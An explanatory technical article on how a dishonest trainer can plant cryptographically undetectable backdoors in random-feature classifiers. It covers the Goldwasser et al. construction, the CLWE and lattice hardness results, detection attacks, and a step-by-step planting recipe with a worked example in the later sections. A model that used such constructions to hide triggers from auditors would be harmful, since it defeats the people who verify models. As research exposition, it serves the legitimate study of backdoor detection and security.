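# Backdoors hidden in the random weights of random-feature networks, undetectable even with full access to the model

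## What are random-feature networks, and what would it mean to hide a backdoor in one?

A random-feature network is a simple neural network in which the trainer draws the first layer's weights at random and never adjusts them. Training on data sets only the output layer, which combines the first layer's results into a prediction. The design is a faster substitute for kernel methods, an older family of learning algorithms. A large part of the finished model should therefore be random numbers, which the trainer supplies. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can instead supply numbers that look random but contain a backdoor, a secret way to change the prediction by slightly altering the input. No efficient test of the weights can reveal the substitution if certain problems from cryptography and graph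 theory are as hard as most specialists believe.

In the 2022 paper's running example, a bank hires an outside company, Snoogle, to train a classifier that takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan and decides whether to approve it. The bank can check accuracy by holding back some labelled records and counting the errors. But Snoogle could build the classifier so that a tiny change to an application, say in the last digits of the requested amount, always secures approval, and then sell customers a "profile-cleaning" service. The bank's test would be very unlikely to catch this, because ordinary records almost never contain an application altered in just that way. The bank could also demand the whole model and have experts inspect every weight, but the paper shows that for random-feature networks this would not reveal the backdoor either.

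People still outsource training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points to commercial training services and to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that a few laboratories train and others use. The networks in the 2022 proofs are far simpler than such models.

### Learning on top of random features

The simplest classifier for the bank is a linear one. Each application is a vector x of D numbers, each number has a weight, and the bank approves the loan when the weighted sum is positive. Linear classifiers train quickly, but they can only divide the applications with a flat boundary. If age enters as a single number, they cannot represent a rule such as "the youngest and the oldest applicants are riskier than those in between".

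Kernel methods avoid this limitation with a similarity function K(x, y). They classify a new input by its similarity to the training examples, which allows curved boundaries of almost any shape. However, they need a table with an entry for every pair of training examples. Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, noted that training on half a million examples could take days on a powerful workstation of the time. They proposed computing a list of random features from each input instead, designed so that the inner product of two lists approximates the kernel. A fast linear method can then learn the classifier from these lists.

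In the form that Goldwasser and colleagues use, each feature is

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

Here gᵢ is a vector of D independent standard Gaussian numbers, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is its inner product with the input (the sum of the coordinate-by-coordinate products), and bᵢ is a random phase, uniform between 0 and 1. These are called random Fourier features, or RFF. Each one projects the input onto a random direction, and its value is the height of a wave along that direction at the projected point.

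It takes only a few lines to see why this reproduces a Gaussian kernel. Multiply a feature of x by the same feature of y and apply the identity cos A · cos B = ½cos(A − B) + ½cos(A + B). The phase cancels in the difference and appears twice in the sum, so averaging over the phase removes the second term and leaves ½cos(2π⟨g, x − y⟩). The average of that over Gaussian g is ½exp(−2π²‖x − y‖²). With m features, twice the average product therefore approaches

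K(x, y) = exp(−2π²‖x − y‖²),

a Gaussian bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/(2π), about 0.16. Two inputs at distance 0.1 have similarity 0.82; at distance 0.5 the similarity is below 0.01. The trainer has to scale the data accordingly, so that applications which deserve similar treatment lie within a few tenths of each other.

Once the features are fixed, the trainer computes all m of them for every training example and fits a linear classifier on top:

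h(x) = sgn(Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(x)),

where sgn gives +1 for a positive sum (approve) and −1 for a negative one (refuse). As a neural network this is a single hidden layer of m cosine units, and only the output weights wᵢ depend on the data. Any efficient method of fitting a linear classifier will do. The 2022 result even covers methods built to resist manipulated inputs, provided that the weighted sum does not come out extremely close to zero on the inputs in question.

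For a single pair of inputs, the approximation error shrinks like 1/√m, where m is the number of features, whatever the input dimension D. Keeping the error below ε for all pairs in a bounded region at once takes more features. Rahimi and Recht proved that on the order of (D/ε²)·log(1/ε) features are enough for a region of fixed size. The honest training algorithm in the 2022 paper accordingly sets m on the order of D·log(D/εδ)/ε², where δ is the permitted probability of failure. *On the Error of Random Fourier Features* (Sutherland and Schneider, 2015) tightened Rahimi and Recht's bounds.

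*The Error Probability of Random Fourier Features is Dimensionality Independent* (2017) claims a bound on the failure probability for the Gaussian kernel that does not depend on D. This bound cannot hold as stated. If m is smaller than D, some direction is perpendicular to every gᵢ, and two inputs that differ only along that direction have identical features. The true kernel between them, however, approaches zero as they move apart. A guarantee for all pairs therefore needs at least as many features as input dimensions.

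Practitioners often use far fewer features than the theory prescribes. On Adult, a benchmark of 32,000 records with 123 inputs each, Rahimi and Recht used 500 features and got a test error of 14.9% after nine seconds of training. An exact kernel machine took seven minutes and got 15.1%. For an ε of 0.1, the theory would have called for more than 12,000 features, even before including the logarithmic factor. Using fewer features can increase the error, however. On a larger benchmark of forest types, the error was 11.6% with 5,000 features and 2.2% with the exact method.

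### A backdoor is a pair of algorithms

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as two efficient algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor is itself a training algorithm. It learns from the same kind of data as an honest one and returns a classifier h, but alongside the classifier it returns a secret key, bk. Activate takes an input x and the key and returns an altered input x′ such that

h(x′) = −h(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r,

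where r is a bound fixed in advance. The bound carries much of the meaning. Without it Activate could meet the definition by handing back some other customer's approved application. The paper measures the change in two ways, by the number of coordinates that differ and by ordinary Euclidean length.

For the cosine network, Activate adds the key to the input, so x′ = x + bk, with the same key for every applicant. The key has k nonzero coordinates and length 2√k, and the dishonest trainer can make k as small a fixed power of D as desired. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this change with √D, roughly the distance within which theory predicts adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs that flip the prediction) in classifiers generally, and by that measure it is small. But it is large relative to the kernel, since a length of 2 or more is over twelve times the bell curve's standard deviation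 of 0.16.

The construction also requires inputs that remain meaningful after someone adds arbitrary real numbers to some of their coordinates, as Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) note in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. A requested loan amount might meet this condition, but it is less clear how a postal address would.

The definition guarantees only that the key holder can reliably produce the altered inputs. It doesn't require these inputs to be hard to find without the key. Honestly trained classifiers also have adversarial examples, and an outsider may be able to find them.

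### What "undetectable" means

The word has a precise sense, borrowed from cryptography. Take two random sources, one producing honestly trained networks and the other producing backdoored ones. A detector is an algorithm A that receives a network Z from one of them and answers 1 or 0. Its advantage is

|Pr[A(Z) = 1 when Z is honest] − Pr[A(Z) = 1 when Z is backdoored]|.

A detector that guesses blindly has advantage 0, and a perfect one has advantage 1. The sources are computationally indistinguishable if every detector that runs in polynomial time has only negligible advantage. "Polynomial time" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a size parameter n, which you can think of as the dimension of the problem. "Negligible" means the advantage eventually drops below 1/n, 1/n², and every other fixed power of 1/n as n grows. The detector may be given both training algorithms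 in full, but not the key or the trainer's private random choices.

This statement is about growing n, so it does not by itself settle how safe a backdoor is from detection in a particular network with 123 inputs. It also covers only efficient detectors. An auditor with unlimited computing time could search through the possible keys, and with enough features the weights contain enough information to identify the right one. Bogdanov and colleagues distinguish this computational undetectability from statistical undetectability, where the two sources have such similar probability distributions that no detector can tell them apart, however long it runs. The 2022 constructions have only the computational kind. Collins and colleagues at one point call the planted weights "statistically indistinguishable" from Gaussian ones, which is a stronger claim than the 2022 theorem supports.

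A backdoor is undetectable with respect to an honest training algorithm, Train, if the classifiers that Backdoor returns are computationally indistinguishable from those that Train returns, for every data distribution. In black-box undetectability, the detector can only submit inputs and see the predictions. In white-box undetectability, it receives the complete description of the model, which for a cosine network means every gᵢ, phase bᵢ and output weight wᵢ. In the random-feature results, the detector may also have the training data. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because anyone with the description can also run the model on any input.

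"White-box" here describes what the detector can see. Much of the literature on attacks uses the word for what the attacker can see, a difference Goldwasser and colleagues point out in a footnote. The dishonest trainer cannot add code that checks inputs for a secret trigger, because a white-box detector would read it. The backdoored network has to compute the same formula as the honest one and differ only in the values of some randomly chosen numbers.

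A backdoor is undetectable only relative to a particular honest training algorithm, Train, meaning that no efficient test can tell the backdoored network from one that Train produced. If Train reliably produces accurate classifiers, then Backdoor must too, since otherwise an accuracy test would tell the two apart. If Train were guaranteed to produce classifiers free of adversarial examples, no efficient test could distinguish Backdoor's classifiers from those, yet anyone with the key could turn any input into an adversarial example. The proof does not cover an honest procedure that goes on to train the first layer, as most neural-network training does, because that procedure is a different Train.

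### What the 2022 paper plants, and what hides it

In the cosine network, the dishonest trainer picks a key bk and draws each gᵢ from a planted distribution instead of the Gaussian one, so that ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is almost always very close to half of an odd number. Adding the key to an input therefore shifts every cosine by about half a turn, plus some number of whole turns. This flips the sign of every feature and of their weighted sum, which reverses the loan decision. No efficient test can distinguish the planted vectors from Gaussian ones as long as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers.

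The second construction concerns networks of ReLU units, which output ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ when it is positive and zero otherwise. In the version that Goldwasser and colleagues analyse, the network approves an input when the average output exceeds a threshold. The planted weights vary slightly more than untampered weights would along a secret direction with few nonzero coordinates. Adding a multiple of this direction, the key, to an input raises the average output past the threshold, so the backdoor can turn refusals into approvals but not the reverse. Hiding the backdoor depends on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is to tell a purely random graph from one in which someone has secretly connected a group of nodes all to each other.

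In both constructions, the trainer tampers only with the random draws for the first layer. The training data are the client's own, and every later step follows the honest algorithm. The core of both proofs is that anyone could run those later steps on a given set of first-layer vectors, so an efficient test that distinguished backdoored networks from honest ones could also be used to distinguish planted vectors from Gaussian ones, which the hardness assumption rules out. The same paper's backdoor based on digital signatures works for any model, but it is guaranteed to be undetectable only to a detector that is limited to querying the model.

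## Which hard lattice problem hides the planted weights?

The planted distribution for the cosine network is called Gaussian pancakes. It looks like an ordinary Gaussian cloud, but its points lie in thin, evenly spaced layers perpendicular to a secret direction. *Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) proved that an efficient test for the layers would give an efficient quantum algorithm for the lattice problems on which the backdoor's secrecy depends. The proof uses CLWE, a continuous version of learning with errors (LWE), which is a problem that underlies many cryptographic schemes.

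### Lattices and their short vectors

A lattice is the set of all points you can reach by adding whole-number multiples of some basis vectors. For example, b₁ = (7, 3) and b₂ = (12, 5) generate every point in the plane with whole-number coordinates, because 3b₂ − 5b₁ = (1, 0) and 12b₁ − 7b₂ = (0, 1). The shortest nonzero vectors in this lattice have length 1, while b₁ and b₂ have lengths of about 7.6 and 13. A basis determines its lattice completely without making the short vectors obvious. Short vectors are easy to find in two dimensions, but finding them becomes much harder as the dimension n grows.

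The gap shortest vector problem, GapSVP, is to decide whether a lattice has a short vector. The input is a lattice, a length d and an approximation factor α. The answer is yes if the shortest nonzero vector has length at most d, and no if it is longer than αd. An algorithm may answer either way for lattices in between. With d = 1 and α = 2, the grid above is a yes case, and the lattice generated by (3, 0) and (0, 3) is a no case.

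The shortest independent vectors problem (SIVP) is to find n linearly independent lattice vectors that are nearly as short as possible. Let L be the smallest length such that the lattice has n independent vectors no longer than L. Each vector in the answer may then be at most αL long. For the grid, L = 1. With α = 2, the pair (1, 1) and (1, −1) is a valid answer, but the original basis is far too long.

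How hard these problems are depends on the approximation factor α. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm runs in polynomial time and finds a nonzero lattice vector at most about 2^(n/2) times as long as the shortest one, where n is the lattice's dimension. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm that achieves a factor polynomial in n, and cryptography relies on the problems being hard for such factors. The fastest known algorithm for GapSVP takes time 2^O(n), according to *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026).

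### Learning with errors

Oded Regev introduced learning with errors (LWE) in 2005, in *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography*. LWE uses a secret vector s of whole numbers and a modulus q, and all arithmetic is done on remainders after division by q. Each sample is a random vector a together with b = ⟨a, s⟩ + e mod q, where e is a small random error. The search problem is to find s from the samples, and the decision problem is to distinguish these samples from pairs in which b is purely random.

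Suppose q = 17 and s = (3, 5). For a = (4, 7), the exact inner product is 47, which is 13 modulo 17, and an error of +1 makes it 14. For a = (10, 2), it is 40, which is 6 modulo 17, and an error of −1 makes it 5. Ordinary elimination recovers s from the exact values 13 and 6, but from 14 and 5 it gives (13, 14), which is far from s. More samples determine s uniquely, but elimination multiplies and adds the errors until the result no longer reveals s.

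The secret in a backdoored network is random, so the problem that protects it has to be hard for random secrets, not just for a few difficult ones. Regev proved that a polynomial-time algorithm for LWE would give a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for GapSVP and SIVP on every lattice. A distinguisher that works for only a non-negligible fraction of secrets would be enough, because one can convert it into a distinguisher that works for all of them.

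Regev's argument needs a quantum computer, so on its own it doesn't rule out that LWE is easy and lattice problems are hard only for classical machines. Peikert found a classical version in 2009. Brakerski, Langlois and colleagues then gave one that works even when q is only polynomial in n, in *Classical Hardness of Learning with Errors* (2013).

### From noisy equations to layers of points

CLWE replaces the whole numbers with real ones. The secret is a unit vector u in n dimensions. A sample is a pair (y, z), where y is a vector of n independent standard Gaussian numbers and

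z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e mod 1.

The error e is Gaussian with standard deviation β, and "mod 1" means only the part after the decimal point remains. If γ = 8, ⟨y, u⟩ = 0.63 and e = 0.01, then z is the fractional part of 5.05, or 0.05. The decision problem is to distinguish these pairs from pairs in which z is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of y.

The first layer of a network contains the vectors y but no z, so the trainer needs a version of CLWE that hides the secret u in the vectors alone. If you keep only the samples whose z is close to 0, then γ⟨y, u⟩ is close to a whole number, so ⟨y, u⟩ is close to a multiple of 1/γ. The remaining vectors lie in layers perpendicular to u, spaced about 1/γ apart. This distribution is called Gaussian pancakes, or homogeneous CLWE. The backdoor uses samples with z close to ½ instead, which puts ⟨y, u⟩ near odd multiples of 1/(2γ).

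This selection also shows that the pancakes are about as hard to detect as CLWE samples. Bruna and colleagues accept each sample with a probability that peaks at z = 0 and falls off over a small width δ. On average, at least a fraction δ/4 of the CLWE samples survive, and the survivors follow the pancake distribution exactly, with noise √(β² + δ²). If z is independent of y, the survivors are ordinary Gaussian vectors. Anyone who could tell pancakes from a Gaussian could therefore solve CLWE by filtering the samples first. The argument also covers the half-integer version, because adding ½ to every z shifts the layers but leaves a uniform z uniform.

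The density of the pancakes at a point y is proportional to

exp(−‖y‖²/2) · Σ_c exp(−(c − γ⟨y, u⟩)²/(2β²)).

The first factor is the usual Gaussian bell curve. The sum has one narrow peak for each layer, where c runs over all whole numbers or, for the backdoor, all halves of odd numbers. The distribution differs from a Gaussian only in t = ⟨y, u⟩, the position along the secret direction, and is exactly Gaussian in all perpendicular directions.

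Collins and colleagues tried two ways of drawing from this density. Their default method draws a Gaussian y, computes z with fresh noise and keeps y if z lies within τ of ½. This replaces the smooth peaks with a hard cut-off and accepts only a fraction of about 2τ of the draws, so a window of τ = 0.01 wastes 98% of the work. Their exact method completes the square in the density, which separates it into a choice of layer and a position within that layer:

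1. Choose c with probability proportional to exp(−c²/(2(γ² + β²))).
2. Draw t from a Gaussian with mean γc/(γ² + β²) and standard deviation β/√(γ² + β²).
3. Draw an ordinary Gaussian vector v and replace its component along u with t, so that y = v + (t − ⟨v, u⟩)u.

For γ = 8 and β = 0.1, the layers are 0.125 apart and each has a standard deviation of 0.0125, a tenth of the spacing. Thirty-two layers lie within two standard deviations of the overall distribution's centre. The method needs only a standard random-number generator. Collins and colleagues confirmed that the formula matches the original density to machine precision.

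The two distributions are very different, and an auditor who knew u could see this by multiplying ⟨y, u⟩ by γ and finding that the results cluster at half-integers. Bruna and colleagues show that for thin layers the statistical distance between pancakes and a Gaussian exceeds ½, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The difficulty of finding u protects the secret.

### What the reductions guarantee, and under which conditions

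The published values of γ depend on the convention for a "standard" Gaussian. Bruna and colleagues use one with variance 1/(2π) in each direction, whereas the random-feature network and the formulas above use variance 1. Dividing their γ and β by √(2π), about 2.5, converts them to the convention used here. Their condition γ ≥ 2√n then becomes γ ≥ 0.8√n.

In the 2022 backdoor, γ is the length of the key, 2√k. Here k replaces n because the secret direction has only k nonzero coordinates. For Gaussians of variance 1, the key is 2.5 times as long as required, so the trainer could shorten it to 0.8√k and still meet the condition.

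Bruna and colleagues prove their theorem by turning an algorithm for CLWE into an algorithm for lattice problems. They start with long random points of an arbitrary lattice and repeatedly produce shorter ones. Each round requires solving a closest-point problem in the dual lattice, the set of all vectors whose inner product with every lattice point is a whole number. The given position is v + w, where v is a dual lattice point and w is the unknown offset from it. For any lattice point x, the inner product ⟨x, v⟩ is a whole number, so ⟨x, v + w⟩ and ⟨x, w⟩ are equal modulo 1.

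The point x and this inner product modulo 1 are therefore almost a CLWE sample with secret direction w. Adding a little Gaussian noise and rescaling removes the remaining difference. An algorithm for CLWE then reveals w, and Regev's quantum procedure uses the solution to produce shorter lattice points. The procedure loses a factor of √n in length, while the CLWE step gains a factor of γ. With γ at least 2√n in the paper's units, each round at least halves the typical length. The proof works even if the CLWE algorithm only distinguishes real samples from random ones, which is all a backdoor detector would do. In that case, the reduction adjusts a guess for w in small random steps and uses the algorithm to reject steps that lead away from w.

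Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE*, found a more direct proof that needs no quantum step. They convert LWE samples into CLWE samples. Adding a little Gaussian noise makes a and b continuous, and dividing by q spreads the coordinates of a evenly between 0 and 1. They then add a random whole number to each coordinate, with probabilities chosen to make the result Gaussian. Because s consists of whole numbers, this changes the inner product by a whole number, which disappears modulo 1. Finally, a random rotation makes the secret's direction uniformly random.

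This conversion requires secrets of a fixed length r, and γ is proportional to r. Gupte and colleagues therefore first reduce standard LWE to LWE with secrets whose entries are all +1 or −1, or with secrets that have only k nonzero entries. The table gives the resulting conditions, with γ converted to Gaussians of variance 1. Here ℓ is the dimension of the original LWE problem, σ is its error width, m is the number of samples, and ω(log λ) is a term that grows faster than log λ, where λ is the security parameter.

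| If this problem is hard | CLWE is hard for γ | and noise β | Condition on the dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GapSVP or SIVP with factor about n/β, for quantum algorithms (Bruna and colleagues) | at least 0.8√n | below 0.4, with γ/β at most polynomial in n | lattice of dimension n |
| GapSVP with factor polynomial in n/β, for classical algorithms (Gupte and colleagues) | about √n, times logarithmic factors | any inverse polynomial | lattice of dimension only √n |
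| LWE in ℓ dimensions (Gupte and colleagues) | O(√n · √(ln m + ω(log λ))) | O(σ√n/q) | n ≥ 2ℓ log₂ q + ω(log λ) |
| LWE in ℓ dimensions, for a secret direction with k nonzero coordinates out of D (Gupte and colleagues) | 0.4√k · √(ln m + ln D + ω(log λ)) | O(σ√k/q) | k log₂(D/k) ≥ (ℓ + 1) log₂ q + ω(log λ) |

The last column shows how much hardness is lost in these proofs. A CLWE problem in 10,000 dimensions is classically as hard as GapSVP in only 100 dimensions. CLWE with a non-sparse secret direction needs at least 12,000 dimensions to inherit the hardness of LWE with ℓ = 500 and q = 4,096. The reduction from LWE therefore offers no meaningful assurance for a network with only 123 inputs, as in the Adult benchmark, although this does not mean that an auditor could find the layers.

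The sparse version in the last row affects how much the backdoor must change the input. If LWE is hard for polynomial-time algorithms, γ can be as small as D^δ for any fixed δ > 0. If LWE is hard even for algorithms that run in time 2^(ℓ^ε) for every ε < 1, γ need only be slightly larger than √(log D). Gupte and colleagues point out that this permits undetectable backdoors that change the input less, measured by either length or number of coordinates changed. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness* describes the stronger assumption as widely used and consistent with known attacks. It is still an additional assumption, which a trainer must rely on to get a very short key.

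### Why averages do not reveal the layers

An auditor would naturally start with the mean and covariance of the first-layer vectors. The mean of the pancakes is exactly zero because the layers are symmetric around the origin. Their covariance matches a Gaussian's except for the variance along u. The spectral test checks for this difference by computing the covariance matrix's eigenvalues, which are all 1 for a true Gaussian.

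Bruna and colleagues calculate the variance with the Poisson summation formula, which converts a sum over evenly spaced points into a sum over frequencies. Take infinitely thin layers at t = j/γ for whole numbers j, with weights exp(−t²/2). The variance is the weighted sum of t² divided by the sum of the weights, and by Poisson's formula this equals

Σ_l (1 − 4π²γ²l²) exp(−2π²γ²l²) / Σ_l exp(−2π²γ²l²),

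with l running over all whole numbers. The terms with l = 0 give 1, which is exactly the Gaussian variance. All other terms contain the factor exp(−2π²γ²) or a still smaller one. The variance therefore differs from 1 by about

8π²γ² · exp(−2π²γ²).

It is slightly below 1 when the layers correspond to integers and slightly above 1 for half-integers. Giving the layers a thickness β makes the difference smaller, since γ² + β² replaces γ² in the exponent. The same calculation works for any fixed higher moment, because evenly spaced points approximate the integral of a smooth bell curve extremely well.

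At γ = 0.5 the difference is 0.14, which is easy to measure. At γ = 1 it is 2 × 10⁻⁷, and an auditor who already knew u would need about 45 trillion vectors to distinguish it from chance. At γ = 8, the value for a key with 16 nonzero coordinates, the difference is about 10⁻⁵⁴⁵. The covariance matrix is useless to the auditor even in these sixteen dimensions, which are far too few for the lattice reductions to guarantee anything.

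An auditor who knew u could detect the planted weights with a different average, that of cos(2πγ⟨y, u⟩). For γ = 8 and β = 0.1, it is about −0.82 for half-integer pancakes and practically zero for a Gaussian. Without knowing u, the auditor has to guess it, and a guess that is not close to u gives almost no signal.

Statistical-query lower bounds make this precise. In the statistical-query model, an algorithm submits a function and receives its average over the distribution, up to an error τ, without seeing individual samples. Moment and spectral tests both work this way. In 2017, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart analysed a closely related distribution with g layers at the roots of a Hermite polynomial, so that its first 2g − 1 moments match the Gaussian's exactly. According to Gupte and colleagues' summary of the result, a statistical-query algorithm that learns the density of a mixture of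 g Gaussians needs n^Ω(g) queries with precision n^−O(g), so the number of queries exceeds any polynomial in n once g grows with n.

Bruna and colleagues proved a similar bound for evenly spaced layers. In units of variance 1, it applies when γ is at least 0.57 and the permitted error τ is at least 4·exp(−π²γ²/2). An algorithm that succeeds with probability η > ½ then needs at least

(2η − 1) · exp(cn) · τ²β²/(4γ²)

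queries, where c is a positive constant. The proof uses the fact that n-dimensional space has exponentially many directions that are far from parallel. Pancakes along any two of them are almost uncorrelated, so a single query can rule out only a few.

These bounds need no unproven assumption, but they apply only to algorithms that work with averages. The reductions from lattice problems cover every efficient algorithm, including ones that do arithmetic on individual vectors, assuming the lattice problems are hard.

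### Where the hardness ends

The covariance test works as an attack when γ is small. Bruna and colleagues show that it succeeds with exp(O(γ²)) samples and comparable time. If γ = n^ε with ε below ½, this is exp(O(n^(2ε))), which is less than exponential in n. The requirement that γ grow like √n therefore can't be relaxed much without losing the guarantee of exponential hardness.

*Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) gives nearly matching bounds for constant noise (β = 0.001). Polynomial regression solves the decision problem in time n^O(γ²). If LWE is as hard as people believe, no algorithm in the paper's parameter range can run faster than n^(γ^(2−4δ)), for any fixed δ > 0. A general attack much faster than polynomial regression in that range would therefore also break LWE.

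Since γ is the length of the key, the covariance test limits how small the trainer can make the change to the input. The limit is low in practice. For a million vectors in 100 dimensions, chance alone moves the largest eigenvalue about 0.02 away from 1, and the layers cause a larger difference only when γ is below about 0.6. Guaranteed secrecy as the network grows requires γ to grow faster than √(log m), because otherwise exp(O(γ²)) is only a polynomial number of samples. The sparse reduction of Gupte and colleagues comes close to this limit. They add that when the nonzero coordinates can take only a few values, an attacker can also try every sparse direction, which takes about as long but needs far fewer samples.

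Very thin layers are vulnerable to a different attack. Suppose first that β = 0. Bruna and colleagues take n + 1 samples (yᵢ, zᵢ) and use LLL to find whole numbers cᵢ, not all zero, that make Σcᵢyᵢ extremely short. Then γ⟨Σcᵢyᵢ, u⟩ is tiny, and it differs from Σcᵢzᵢ by a whole number. That must be the whole number nearest Σcᵢzᵢ, so subtracting it gives an ordinary linear equation for u without any "mod 1". Repeating this n times gives enough equations to solve for u in polynomial time.

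The method still works if β is exponentially small, but it fails for thicker layers. The combination multiplies the errors by the coefficients cᵢ, which are very large. If β is only polynomially small, the combined error wraps around the interval from 0 to 1 many times and makes the equation useless. A dishonest trainer therefore has to make the layers thin enough for the key to work reliably but not exponentially thin.

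Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, also showed that LLL recovers the secret direction from n + 1 noiseless samples, and that no method can do it with fewer. Diakonikolas and Kane obtained a similar result at the same time in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (2021). Non-Gaussian component analysis is the general problem of finding the one direction in which data are not Gaussian. Researchers had taken the failure of sum-of-squares algorithms, a powerful family of optimisation methods, as evidence that no efficient algorithm existed for such problems. LLL succeeded because it exploits the exact arithmetic relations between samples. Lower bounds for statistical queries or sum-of-squares methods are therefore weaker evidence for the backdoor's secrecy than the reductions from lattice problems. The reductions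 do not conflict with the LLL result, because the pancakes in the hard range have layers of non-negligible thickness.

In LWE, the ratio of the modulus to the error, q/σ, corresponds to the thinness of the layers in pancakes. According to *Unclonable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory* (2025), attacks that take less than exponential time seem to need a ratio of at least 2^Ω(√(n log q)). A polynomial ratio, which is enough for pancakes with polynomially thin layers, is far below that.

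Bruna and colleagues proposed CLWE partly as a way to attack lattice problems. Their covariance test takes the same time as Arora and Ge's comparable algorithm for LWE but is much simpler, which they took as a sign that CLWE might be easier to attack. But they knew of no method that improved on the best lattice algorithms. Gupte and colleagues also gave a reduction in the opposite direction, from CLWE with discrete secrets to LWE, so a better attack on LWE could threaten these backdoors.

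Recent work still treats CLWE as hard. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (2025), which studies compressing data with random projections, bases a lower bound on CLWE and cites both the quantum and the classical reduction. But nobody has proved that GapSVP or SIVP is hard at polynomial approximation factors, and an efficient quantum algorithm for them would remove the guarantee of Bruna and colleagues' theorem.

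## How is the backdoor planted in a random Fourier feature network?

Goldwasser and colleagues write the honest algorithm so that it is easy to swap the distribution of the first-layer weight vectors without changing anything else. A general procedure, Train-RandomFeatures, takes a number of features m and a distribution to draw them from. It draws the features, computes them for every training example and calls a separate routine, Train-Halfspace, to fit the output weights. The honest algorithm, Train-RFF, runs this procedure with ordinary random Fourier features. The dishonest one, Backdoor-RFF, first draws a key and runs the same procedure with features that depend on the key.

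### The construction step by step

1. Draw a random direction u in k dimensions and multiply it by 2√k. Call the result ω.
2. Choose k of the D input coordinates at random. Put the entries of ω on them and zeros everywhere else. This is the key, bk.
3. For each of the m features, draw k numbers from the half-integer pancake distribution with secret direction u and frequency γ = 2√k. Put them on the chosen coordinates and fill the other D − k coordinates with independent standard Gaussian numbers. This is the weight vector gᵢ.
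4. Draw each phase bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1, as the honest algorithm does.
5. Fit the output weights to the client's data with the honest routine.
6. Deliver the network and keep bk. To activate the backdoor on an input x, compute x + bk.

Goldwasser and colleagues call the distribution in step 3 sparse Gaussian pancakes. The D-dimensional vectors still lie in evenly spaced layers, but the direction perpendicular to the layers has only k nonzero coordinates.

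Suppose a network has D = 10 inputs and the key uses k = 4 of them, so its length is 2√4 = 4. If u = (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), then ω = (2, −2, 2, 2). (A real draw would give four numbers of different sizes.) If the trainer picks coordinates 2, 5, 6 and 9, the key is

bk = (0, 2, 0, 0, −2, 2, 0, 0, 2, 0).

To draw a weight vector g, the trainer can use the exact sampling method of Collins and colleagues. The trainer starts with four ordinary Gaussian numbers, say (0.312, −1.104, 0.386, 0.789), whose inner product with ω is 5.182. The trainer then picks a random layer, say 7.5, and a small random offset, say 0.002, and shifts the four numbers along u until the inner product is 7.502. This gives (0.602, −1.394, 0.676, 1.079). The trainer puts these numbers on coordinates 2, 5, 6 and 9 of g and fills the other six coordinates with fresh Gaussian numbers. The key is zero on those six coordinates,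 so ⟨g, bk⟩ is also 7.502. For the next weight vector, the inner product might be near −1.5 or 3.5, with four quite different numbers.

The nonzero entries of the key always have a root-mean-square size of 2, so with a larger k the key changes more inputs without changing each one by more on average.

The published algorithm for the planted features contains a misplaced bracket. It gives the feature as cos(2π⟨g, x⟩ + b), but the honest feature is cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)). With b between 0 and 1, the published version would shift each wave by less than a sixth of a turn, whereas the honest phase can be anywhere in a full turn. The backdoored network would then use a different formula from the honest one, and a white-box detector could tell them apart by reading it. The paper's proof uses the correct formula.

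### Why adding the key reverses the decision

Take one feature and write A = 2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b) for its angle at the original input. Write ⟨g, bk⟩ = c + η, where c is half of an odd number and η is the small offset from it. At the altered input, the feature is

φ(x + bk) = cos(A + 2πc + 2πη) = −cos(A + 2πη).

The second step holds because 2πc is an odd multiple of π, which is a half turn plus some number of whole turns. If η were zero, the feature would change sign exactly.

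Suppose that in the example ⟨g, x⟩ + b is 0.1, ignoring whole turns. The feature is cos(0.2π) = 0.809. Adding the key increases the position by 7.502, to 7.602, and the feature becomes cos(2π · 7.602) = −0.802. An exact flip would have given −0.809, so the offset of 0.002 caused an error of 0.007.

The same thing happens to all m features, whatever their phases and layers, so their weighted sum changes from S to approximately −S. This reverses the decision but preserves its strength, so a clear refusal becomes an equally clear approval and a marginal refusal becomes a marginal approval. Activate needs neither the network nor the current decision to do this. Subtracting the key works too, since the negative of half an odd number is also half an odd number.

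The backdoor also affects the estimate of the kernel that the features approximate. Since x and x + bk are at least 2 apart, their true similarity is practically zero. But the planted features at x + bk are the negatives of those at x, so the estimate is near −1. With as many features as the theory prescribes, a network without the backdoor almost never has such a pair of inputs within the region the theory covers. An efficient method of finding such a pair from the weights would therefore detect the backdoor, which the lattice assumption rules out.

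### How close to a half-integer is close enough?

The offsets must be small enough that their combined effect cannot cancel the flip. Let τ be an upper limit on the size of every offset. A cosine changes by no more than its angle does, and the angle changes by 2πη, so each feature misses an exact flip by at most 2πτ. Goldwasser and colleagues scale the output weights to length 1, which leaves the decisions unchanged. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the total error:

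|S(x + bk) + S(x)| ≤ 2π√m · τ.

The decision flips whenever |S(x)| is larger than the right-hand side, which doesn't depend on x. So once all m offsets are within τ, the key works on every input whose weighted sum is far enough from zero, including unseen ones.

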